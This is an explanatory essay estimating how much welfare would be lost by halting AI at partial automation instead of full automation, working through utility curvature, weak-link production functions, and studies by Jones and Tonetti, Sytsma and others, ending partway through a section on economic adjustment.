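# How much welfare is lost by stopping at partial automation instead of explosive growth

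## The question and the economics it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise living standards by a large but limited amount, or it could set off economic growth faster than the world has ever sustained. Which happens depends mostly on how many tasks machines can do. Under partial automation, machines do a large share of economic tasks, but some essential tasks still need people. Those tasks are weak links, which limit total output however productive everything else becomes. Under full automation, machines can do every task that goes into producing goods and ideas, including research, so people no longer limit how fast the economy grows. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. After that point, growth becomes explosive, at many times the historical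 2% a year. It could mean a permanent 10% a year or, in the limiting case, a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at a finite date.

The step to full automation may also carry grave risks, up to human extinction, so it matters what the step is worth. The welfare lost by stopping early is a better measure of that than total output, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This loss is the value to people of the full-automation future, if it goes well, minus the value to them of the partial-automation future.

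Suppose AI could double everyone's consumption, once and safely. Under one standard assumption about how people value consumption, that doubling would provide half the welfare gain of infinite consumption. Under another common assumption, the gain from infinite consumption would be infinitely larger than the gain from doubling. The welfare lost by stopping at partial automation therefore depends mostly on which assumption is right and how much partial automation could raise consumption.

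### Two opposed intuitions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, holds that people can have nearly all of the benefits of AI without superhuman general systems. He proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run a neural network, which he calls closing the Gates. The caps are meant to stop anyone from building a system that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and more capable than human experts. He thinks they might curtail "surprisingly little" of what people want to do with AI. Systems of the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were already powerful, and in his view people had only begun to find uses for them. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computation to train. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation GPT-4 did. Developers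 can also combine general and narrow systems into composites whose parts people can inspect.

Aguirre lists things that might need superhuman AI, including cures for all diseases, the reversal of ageing, fusion power, molecular manufacturing and mind uploading. He expects people with good tools to achieve many of these anyway, but later. *Engineering the future*, a web chapter of the same essay, Keep The Future Human, claims that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" but admits that slower cures are "a real cost". It argues for waiting because a society can still build the more powerful systems once it knows how to do so safely, but would get no second chance after a catastrophe caused by rushing.

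Others think that giving up explosive growth means giving up most of what AI has to offer. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to bring trillions of digital workers and robots, and they call a tenfold rise in gross domestic product (GDP) a "very conservative" estimate of the result. They also expect goods that do not exist yet, and medicine that could reverse ageing. The three run Mechanize, a labor-automation company, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fortune reported the company's prediction that "completely automating labor" would bring explosive growth.

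Neither side measures the difference between the two futures. Aguirre starts from a list of human goals (he suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as the nearest thing to a consensus) and judges that limited AI is probably enough to meet them. Barnett and colleagues compare full automation with the present day, so they don't show how much of the gain partial automation would bring. We need a little economics to put the two claims on the same scale.

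### Levels and growth rates

Consumption per person is what an average person uses in a year, including food, housing, medical care and travel. It is smaller than output per person because part of output goes into new machines and buildings. Average consumption in the United States is around $40,000, the figure *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses.

A level gain multiplies consumption once, by a factor x, and growth then returns to its ordinary rate. A higher growth rate raises consumption further above its ordinary path every year. The two can look alike for a while, because an economy that doubles over ten years on top of its ordinary growth will grow at about 9% a year until the doubling is complete.

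| Years from now | 2% growth | One immediate doubling, then 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $49,000 | $98,000 | $104,000 |
| 20 | $59,000 | $119,000 | $269,000 |
| 40 | $88,000 | $177,000 | $1,810,000 |

The doubled economy stays ahead for about nine years. After forty years, people in the fast-growing economy consume ten times as much as people in the doubled one and 45 times as much as Americans do today. By comparison, Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries.

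### Utility and its ceiling

Utility is a number economists use to represent how good a year of life is to the person living it. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more dollar, and it falls as people get richer. The welfare calculation depends mainly on how fast it falls. In the standard utility function, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), marginal utility is c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ (gamma) is the curvature. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

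Adding up those marginal dollars gives the function itself:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ = 1, the fraction's denominator is zero, so the logarithm replaces the fraction: u(c) = ū + log c. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, whose utility Jones fixes at zero. When γ is above 1, the fraction is negative, so without a positive ū every life would have lower utility than death.

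Whether utility has a ceiling depends on how much each doubling of consumption adds to it. If today's consumption is 1 and γ = 2, so that u(c) = ū − 1/c, the first doubling adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The total gain never exceeds 1, so utility never exceeds ū. Utility has a ceiling for any γ above 1, because each doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds about 0.69, and since consumption can keep doubling, utility has no limit. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. At γ = 0.5, for example, the first adds 0.83 and the second 1.17.

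The ceiling is a property of the formula, and nobody has observed it. The formula extrapolates evidence on γ from people at existing living standards to living standards nobody has reached.

Whether a gain of 1 is large depends on what a whole year of life is worth in the same units. Economists estimate this from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk has a VSL of $10 million. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, though none of them would necessarily accept that sum to die. Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers use about this value, and that it implies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than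 a year's GDP per person.

Jones spreads the $10 million over the forty years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption. With today's consumption as the unit, a year of life now has a utility of 6, so ū is 6 in the logarithmic case, 7 for γ = 2, and 6.5 for γ = 3. The utility of one year is then as follows.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
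|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 | 6.50 |

The answer to the opening example is in the middle column, where doubling consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 6.5 and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Even the gain from infinite consumption is only a sixth of what a year of life is already worth, so a person with this utility function would be indifferent between seven years at today's consumption and six years of infinite wealth. Jones's practical conclusion, as he told Stanford GSB Insights (2024), was that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", but that conclusion fails completely in the γ = 1 column.

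The constant ū cancels when one subtracts the welfare of one future from that of another, provided the same people live equally long in both. The VSL therefore does not affect the welfare loss measured in units of utility, but it is needed to compare that loss with a risk to life.

### Discounting

The calculation adds up many years of each future and discounts later years, which means giving them less weight. Jones's main case uses an effective discount rate of 2% a year. One percentage point is for the yearly chance that a person dies, and the other is for impatience after an allowance for new births. At that rate, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as one today, and a constant stream of utility that lasts forever is worth fifty times its yearly amount.

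The discount rate applies to utility, not dollars. Market interest rates partly reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and value a dollar less. γ already accounts for that, so discounting utility at a market rate counts the effect twice.

Discounting favors the level gain, which comes at once, over fast growth, which takes about nine years to overtake it. A lower discount rate puts more weight on distant years, when the utility gap between the two again depends on γ. At γ = 2, the doubled economy in the first table trails the 10% economy by 0.20 units of utility after forty years but by only 0.07 after a hundred, because ordinary growth slowly brings it toward the same upper limit on utility. With logarithmic utility, the gap widens from 2.3 to 6.9 over the same sixty years.

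### Why the comparison needs three futures

Most economic studies of whether AI is worth its dangers compare a world with transformative AI to a world without it. In Jones's richer model, AI brings either 10% growth or an immediate singularity, and the alternative is 2% growth with no AI. In the abstract of the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones likewise asks under what conditions society should continue or stop. This comparison is right for a choice between AI and no AI, but it doesn't measure what is lost by stopping at partial automation, because it credits explosive growth with gains that partial automation would have brought anyway.

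The second table gives the size of the error. At γ = 2, infinite consumption is worth 1 unit of utility more than today's consumption. Full automation can add only half of that unit if partial automation has already doubled consumption, and a tenth if partial automation has raised it tenfold. The two-way comparison therefore overstates the value of going further by a factor of two in the first case and ten in the second. The overstatement is smaller with logarithmic utility. After forty years, 10% growth is worth 3.0 units more than 2% growth and 2.3 units more than a doubling followed by 2% growth.

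Jones's simpler model lets society stop part-way, but it doesn't include the option of doubling consumption without risking extinction. Each year of AI-driven growth carries the same chance of extinction, either 1% or 2% (numbers Jones says he made up to illustrate the trade-off). At γ = 2 and the lower risk, his planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%.

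The same gap matters for a more recent argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people now alive and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, much as a patient accepts dangerous surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom adds, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), that the life to be gained would plausibly be of "immensely higher quality" than the life at risk. How much higher depends on the life people would otherwise have, which partial automation would also improve. But his case also depends heavily on longer lives, which the consumption figures do not measure.

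Comparing the three futures lets us check Aguirre's claim that partial automation would secure nearly all of the possible gain. If partial automation multiplies consumption by x, it secures a share 1 − x^(1−γ) of the welfare gain from infinite consumption, measured in a single year. If "nearly all" means nine tenths, consumption must rise about threefold when γ is 3, tenfold when γ is 2, and a hundredfold when γ is 1.5. If γ is 1 or less, no finite increase is enough. Barnett and colleagues treat a tenfold increase as a low estimate for full automation, so at γ = 2 Aguirre's claim requires partial automation to achieve that much. A doubling would be enough only if γ were above 4.3.

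The middle option assumes that society can stop at partial automation and that partial automation is safe. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes a post in which Mechanize poses the choice between agents that automate entire jobs and tools that only assist, and he sums up the company's position as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". If Mechanize is right, society can't stop there, and any estimate of the welfare forgone is for an option that doesn't exist. Aguirre expects partial automation to bring weapons risks, mass manipulation and large job losses, and calls these manageable in principle, so "safe" can only mean that it adds no appreciable risk of extinction.

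### The steps of the calculation

1. Define the two futures, including the date at which they part. Everything that happens before that date belongs to both and cancels out.
2. Estimate the level gain x that partial automation adds to consumption, given the weak links that remain.
3. Choose the curvature γ, and with it whether utility has a ceiling.
4. Compute the discounted utility of each future and subtract. The result is the welfare forgone.
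5. Correct the result for what average consumption leaves out: longer lives, goods that do not exist yet, who receives the gains, and how many people there are to enjoy them.
6. Use the VSL to convert the corrected loss into a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of human extinction at which going on to full automation is still worth the gamble.

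## Defining the two futures and when they part

Stopping at partial automation could mean three policies. A society could limit the most general AI systems and let all other automation continue, as Aguirre proposes. It could freeze automation, so that people keep every task they do today. Or it could postpone full automation.

The policies differ in how they affect later growth. Under a limit on general systems, firms keep automating tasks one at a time, and living standards can keep rising at roughly the usual rate. A freeze ends that process. Under a delay, people who live long enough still get everything full automation offers, and the loss is what it would have added during the years of waiting.

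### What a freeze would have cost since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out how much growth the United States would have lost if it had frozen automation in 1950. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential, which either people or machines can do. They measure growth by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, and divide it into two parts:

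productivity growth = general improvement + (machines' share of costs × machines' lead)

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks, plus anything that raises output across the board. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that general improvement was at most −0.1% a year and the machines' lead was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying that lead by machines' average share of costs, 35%, and adding general improvement gives about 1.2% a year, the growth shown in official statistics. Nearly all of it comes from the machines' lead.

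Suppose the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks, but those machines had kept improving as fast as they really did. Their output would have become so cheap that firms' spending shifted toward the tasks people still did. By 2023 the machines' share of costs would have been close to zero, rather than the actual 42%, and their faster improvement would have hardly raised overall productivity. At least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. Compounded over the 73 years, productivity would have risen by at most 12%, instead of about 140%.

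The 87% loss depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.3 in the baseline. At σ = 0.1 the loss is at least 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The loss is smaller when tasks are harder to substitute for one another (a lower σ) because automation then accounts for less of the growth. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on fewer, and output per worker rises. A lower σ makes this effect smaller, so more of the growth must have come from people getting better at their work, which a freeze would not have stopped.

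The measure of automation is a bigger problem. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. The answers imply that each year machines take over 1.7% of the tasks people still do. If the true rate was half that, the minimum for the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't give a figure for the lost growth in that case, but a lead that small can account for only about 3% of productivity growth. In their January draft, the freeze eliminated essentially all productivity growth. The 87% estimate dates from March, and they still warn that the numbers may change.

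They also assume that researchers would have improved machines and people at the same pace under a freeze. Researchers would more likely have turned to helping people do the remaining tasks better, which would have reduced the loss. But a poorer country would also have had less to spend on research.

Automation accounts for a smaller share of total growth than of productivity growth, because productivity is only one source of growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of total growth at around half.

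If Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, much of the 2% annual growth came from giving machines new tasks, so it would not continue by itself under a freeze on automation, though people often speak as if it would. A country that froze automation would get a level gain and then very little growth. A level gain followed by ordinary growth therefore fits a limit on general systems, not a freeze.

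The losses from a freeze build up over time, so a freeze of two or three years would be hard to distinguish from a delay. When Jones and Tonetti simulate a freeze in automation from 1987, retail trade and software each lose half of their productivity growth over the next thirty years, and the computer industry loses a fifth.

### Why full automation can make growth explode

With σ below 1, every task is a weak link. If machines could do every task but one in infinite quantity, total output would equal whatever people produced at the remaining task. Better machines would add nothing more, so output could grow only as fast as the number of workers times their productivity at that task.

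Once machines do every task, output is B × K, where K is the stock of machines and B is what each unit of it produces. If society invests 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the values Jones and Tonetti use, the stock grows at a rate of 0.2B − 0.05 a year. At B = 0.4, which fits their starting ratio of capital to output, growth is 3%. If B doubles, growth rises to 11%, and if it doubles again, to 27%. The formula does not include the size of the workforce, and since machines also do the research, no human input limits how fast B rises.

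There is an awkward case in between, in which the share of tasks people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth may or may not explode then. Jones and Tonetti show that it depends on a number they call Φ (phi), which is roughly the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. Research spending is itself a share of output. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth pays for a bigger one, and growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at

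Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is higher when machines improve quickly, and lower when new ideas are hard to find or tasks are hard to replace.

Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for the private business sector as a whole. With population growing at 1% a year, output per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, though the economy would approach that rate very slowly. For the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. The 0.95 estimate is too close to 1 to rule out explosive growth safely. In a simplified version of their formula, Φ passes 1 at an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, and their estimate of that rate, which came from ChatGPT, is 1.7%.

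*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, also finds, in a model of linked innovating sectors, that growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Partial automation rules out explosive growth only if some tasks are never automated. An economy in which people do 10% of tasks this decade, 5% the next and 2% the one after may be on its way to the full-automation future, even though people always have some tasks left.

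### How soon the paths separate

Jones and Tonetti ran their model forward under two assumptions. In one, AI continues the historical pattern and machines keep the lead they have had since 1950. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry. Under each assumption, they simulated a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and the case in between.

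| | Machines keep their past lead | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Output per person in 2040, relative to steady growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Output per person in 2060, relative to steady growth | 1.13 times | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Eventual growth if people keep 3% of tasks | 0.5% | 0.5% |

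If machines keep their past lead, full and incomplete automation show no visible difference for about 75 years. In every version, growth rises slowly to around 2.5% after 50 years. The delay is less surprising given how much is left to automate. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year, that share would take 109 years to fall to 3%. At 4% a year, the starting rate in the computer version, it would take 46 years. The simulated times are shorter because automation speeds up over time.

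If all machines improve like computers, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones revised these figures in slides from May 2026, where growth reaches 13% in this scenario but only 3% if past trends continue.

The date when the two futures part matters because, at the 2% discount rate, a unit of utility 75 years away counts for less than a quarter of a unit today. But the simulated dates are too late for most policies. The 3% in the model is a technological limit that the economy reaches only near the end. If a government restricted general systems next year, it would slow automation while people still did far more than 3% of tasks, and the two futures would begin to part then.

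Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can cause large losses. Society might then have to decide whether to accept the risk decades before the two income paths visibly diverge.

The bottom row of the table is a problem for the partial-automation future. If a fixed set of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is well below today's 2%. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% figure for that rate by introspection, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one given how little general improvement they find in the historical figures. If consumption doubled and then grew at 0.5% a year, an economy that skipped the doubling but kept growing at 2% would overtake it after 47 years. But the second economy would have to keep automating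 to sustain 2%, and would eventually be left with the same tasks that need people. A growth rate of 2% after the level gain is defensible for the first few decades, but a calculation that runs for centuries should also include a 0.5% case.

Some critics think all these dates are far too late. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because general-purpose robots should arrive around then.

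Part of this criticism is hard to dismiss, because the historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and so barely reflect systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. The case for robots is weaker. It relies on the finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that AI can complete ever longer tasks. But METR measures software and research work, and the extension to physical labor is Bayesian Investor's own claim. The blogger also expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in areas such as energy. If that is right, growth under full automation would be very fast but limited by the energy supply, and a singularity would be the wrong upper bound for the calculation.

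### Tools against agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, compares two futures that resemble partial and full automation. In Tool World, AI consists of specialized systems that only assist people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can multiply.

In this standard model, output depends on capital, labor and technology, and technology advances as researchers find new ideas. Tools affect only research, where they make each researcher as productive as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without AI. Agents are workers that can each do the work of one to ten people in ordinary production, and can also do research at one to twenty times a human researcher's pace. The number of agents depends on how much society spends on computing hardware, between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year, and on how much hardware an agent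 needs. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware. Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045 with different values drawn from the ranges.

| | Average growth | Median growth | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
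| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Sytsma's headline figure is a growth gap of 3.8 percentage points a year. The table shows that this is the gap between Agent World and Tool World, which is the comparison needed here. The gap between Agent World and a world without AI would be 4.0 points. The median gap is only 2.6 points.

The summary figures for the size of the economy are less consistent. Sytsma describes Agent World in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World, while the detailed results give 3.55. All of these are averages, pulled up by a few simulations with enormous growth, some of which make Agent World several orders of magnitude larger. The median growth rates imply a much smaller ratio, about 1.65. In 2% of the simulations, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because agents are scarce and not very good.

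Even the median probably overstates the loss from stopping at partial automation. AI raises Tool World's output by only 3% after twenty years because, as Sytsma defines that world, AI tools help researchers find ideas but never take over tasks in factories, offices or hospitals. Under partial automation, machines do a large share of such tasks, so the economy should be richer than Tool World's.

Agent World's assumptions deliberately favor fast growth. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, that nothing disrupts the transition, and that agents can perfectly replace every worker, so production has no weak links. Sytsma calls the two worlds boundary scenarios and concedes that Agent World would probably grow much more slowly if people and AI turned out to need each other. However, ending the simulations in 2045 lowers the estimated loss, because the gap in many of them is still widening then.

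One of the report's findings appears to support Jones and Tonetti's view that the gains come at the end, but it can't show what would happen to one economy if agents went from 50% to 90% of its researchers. In simulations where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up 90% or more, the growth gap reaches at least 25 percentage points by 2045. Sytsma reads this as a threshold at which there are enough agents to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. However, the comparison is between different simulations grouped by their outcomes, and those with the highest share of AI researchers are also those in which agents are cheap, numerous and filling the rest of the economy.

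Sytsma also estimates that if agents could multiply one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of 2025 GDP in the median simulation, with a 90% range from 20% to 380%. A one-year delay would lose roughly that much output through 2045. The estimate is in money, discounted at 8% a year, and converting it to welfare requires the same correction for falling marginal utility as the other estimates.

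### Whether partial automation can last

A limit on general systems lets other automation continue, so the economy might not stay partly automated.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn each task from data generated whenever anyone does it, so people who do the remaining work train their own replacements. Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how easily one task can replace another and how quickly extra data stops being useful. If tasks are easy to replace, firms can rely on the ones machines already do well. The others then generate comparatively little data, and automation may stop part-way. If every task is essential, firms have to keep doing the ones machines do badly. Data on those tasks accumulate, and machines eventually learn them too.

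Weak links keep the gain from partial automation bounded, and in this model they also keep partial automation from lasting. Data from one task may also help machines with other tasks. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, full automation follows no matter how easy tasks are to replace.

Full automation may follow slowly. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks people do falls with a long tail, because people remain cheaper for some tasks long after machines could do them. Once the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes at a finite date. The argument is theoretical and assumes that enough data will make a machine competitive at any task. That assumption would fail where customers want a person, as in professional sport, or where the law requires one.

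Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies a narrower feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research on AI, and asks whether progress could keep accelerating without more computing hardware or human researchers. In this model, AI never takes over all of the research, but the share left to people can keep shrinking. Acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is the amount of research AI can do on the available hardware. The capability condition must also hold, which means that each doubling must more than double the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research.

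For the capability condition, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, and this result applies to AI research rather than the whole economy. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and this need could slow progress.

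Still, the result suggests that rules against fully autonomous researchers might not prevent a runaway acceleration, because partly automated laboratories might be enough to start one. Aguirre would set his limits in units of computation, but the same amount of computation does more as software improves, so the limits would have to tighten over time to keep the same effect.

Partial automation is possible under both models, but they suggest that it would need continuing enforcement, and that the calculation should give it an end date unless there is reason to think the enforcement would hold. If a limit on automation lasts thirty years and then ends, the welfare lost is the loss from getting full automation thirty years late, which can be far smaller than the loss from never getting it.

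## Estimating what partial automation adds to output

Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Tasks that people still have to do similarly limit the level gain x from partial automation. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else in the economy changes. Its only inputs are the share of spending that goes to those tasks and the elasticity of substitution σ.

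### The weak-links formula

Divide all tasks into two groups, those that machines take over and those that stay as they are. Call the groups' outputs Y₁ and Y₂. Total output Y then follows from

Y^(−p) = a₁Y₁^(−p) + a₂Y₂^(−p), with p = (1 − σ)/σ

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. As long as σ is below 1, p is positive, so the more a group produces, the smaller its term becomes.

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals its group's share of spending. If the tasks machines take over account for a share s of spending, the term for the remaining tasks is (1 − s)Y^(−p).

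Now let Y₁ become infinite. Its term falls to zero, so the new level of output, Y′, satisfies

Y′^(−p) = (1 − s)Y^(−p)

Raising both sides to the power −1/p gives the factor by which output rises:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The remaining tasks produce the same amount as before. Output rises only because each unit of that work is now combined with unlimited amounts of everything else.

| What machines do infinitely well | Share of spending (s) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
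|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of labor's tasks | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good software would raise output by about 1% or 2% unless σ is well above 0.5. When software's share of spending, s, is small, the percentage gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), which equals s at σ = 0.5. The 2% figure comes from the size of the software publishing industry, so it leaves out programmers who work at banks and hospitals. Even if including them doubled the share, the gain would be only about 4% at σ = 0.5.

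The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's approximation of automating all cognitive work. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of that pay. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 19% (they report 18%).

The bottom row is easy to misread because Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to 95% of *tasks*, but s is a share of *spending*, and human tasks cost more than automated ones. By their figures, people did 19% of tasks in 2023 and received 58% of income. If people eventually keep 5% of tasks, and today's pay is spread evenly over the 19%, the tasks they keep account for 15% of today's spending, so s is 85%. The gain is then 2.2 times at σ = 0.3 and 6.6 times at σ = 0.5, far below the figures in that row.

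Once machines are good at their tasks, the gain in output depends more on σ than on how much better the machines get. The next table uses the same production function with s set to one third, but with finite improvements.

| Machines' productivity at a third of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Rises tenfold | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.48 |
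| Becomes infinite | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |

At σ = 0.3, doubling productivity adds 14 of the 19 percentage points that infinite productivity would add. If σ is low, the gain is therefore small almost regardless of how capable AI becomes at cognitive work. For modest improvements, σ hardly matters, as the top row shows.

### Evidence on σ

One way to tell whether σ is above or below 1 is to see how a good's share of total spending changes when its price falls. If σ is below 1, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so the share shrinks. This happened to farming, which now makes up 1% or 2% of American GDP. If σ is above 1, the share grows, as it did for British textiles when power looms made cloth cheap during the Industrial Revolution.

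Computers have recently followed the same pattern as farming. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, though it doesn't show how far below. The evidence is stronger because computers were spreading to new tasks at the same time, which should have raised their share.

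Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. They cite a mean of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022), 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021), and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025). These estimates are upper bounds on σ because they also count the new tasks firms give machines when machines get cheaper, while σ covers only substitution with the division of tasks held fixed. The true value could therefore be lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use. Bayesian Investor attributes a value of 0.2 to Jones, which would cut the gain from automating half of labor's tasks to 11%. The blogger replies that σ stops mattering once the weak links are gone, but that applies only to full automation, because partial automation leaves some weak links by definition.

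Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. Their value comes from Humlum's (2019) estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. They acknowledge that other occupation-based estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

The case for a much higher σ comes from Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, now of Mechanize. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. To estimate how easily remote work replaces other work, he looked at the Covid pandemic, when about a third of workers began working from home. GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall could be due to people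 who stopped working altogether. He fitted a production function to data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He also cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggests about 4.

Neither piece of evidence is convincing for this purpose. Many office workers did the same tasks from home during the pandemic, but that doesn't show that more office work could make up for missing nurses or warehouse staff. Large government payments were also supporting the economy at the time. Barnett concedes that the data might instead mean that remote tasks make up much more than 34% of the economy, but he argues that the gain from automating them would then be huge anyway. However, under the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5, output would double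 only if remote tasks accounted for half of all spending, and would rise tenfold only if they accounted for nine tenths.

The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers have the same flaw as those for labor and capital, because firms can reassign tasks from one group to the other. An elasticity measured from small changes may also not hold for huge ones. For example, insurers might replace in-person work with remote work quite easily, while hospitals can't. If remote work became a thousand times more abundant, hospital care would be scarce by comparison, and the elasticity for the whole economy would fall.

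If Barnett is right that σ is above 1, his result helps the case for stopping early. No single task would then cap output, and automating remote work alone could raise output more than tenfold. Aguirre's claim requires a tenfold rise in consumption when γ is 2.

An elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.5 fits the evidence best. Barnett treats 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, by analogy with how easily people replace food with other goods, but the studies of capital and labor suggest it is more likely the top of the plausible range.

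### Letting the rest of the economy adjust

Taken literally, "nothing else changes" means that displaced workers sit idle and nobody builds more machines for the tasks machines already did. Both assumptions make the gain too small. The table relaxes them one at a time, again for the case in which machines become infinitely productive at half of labor's tasks.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
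| Displaced workers stay idle | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 1.48 | 2.00 | 4.68 |
| Capital also grows until its return is back to normal | 2.69 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

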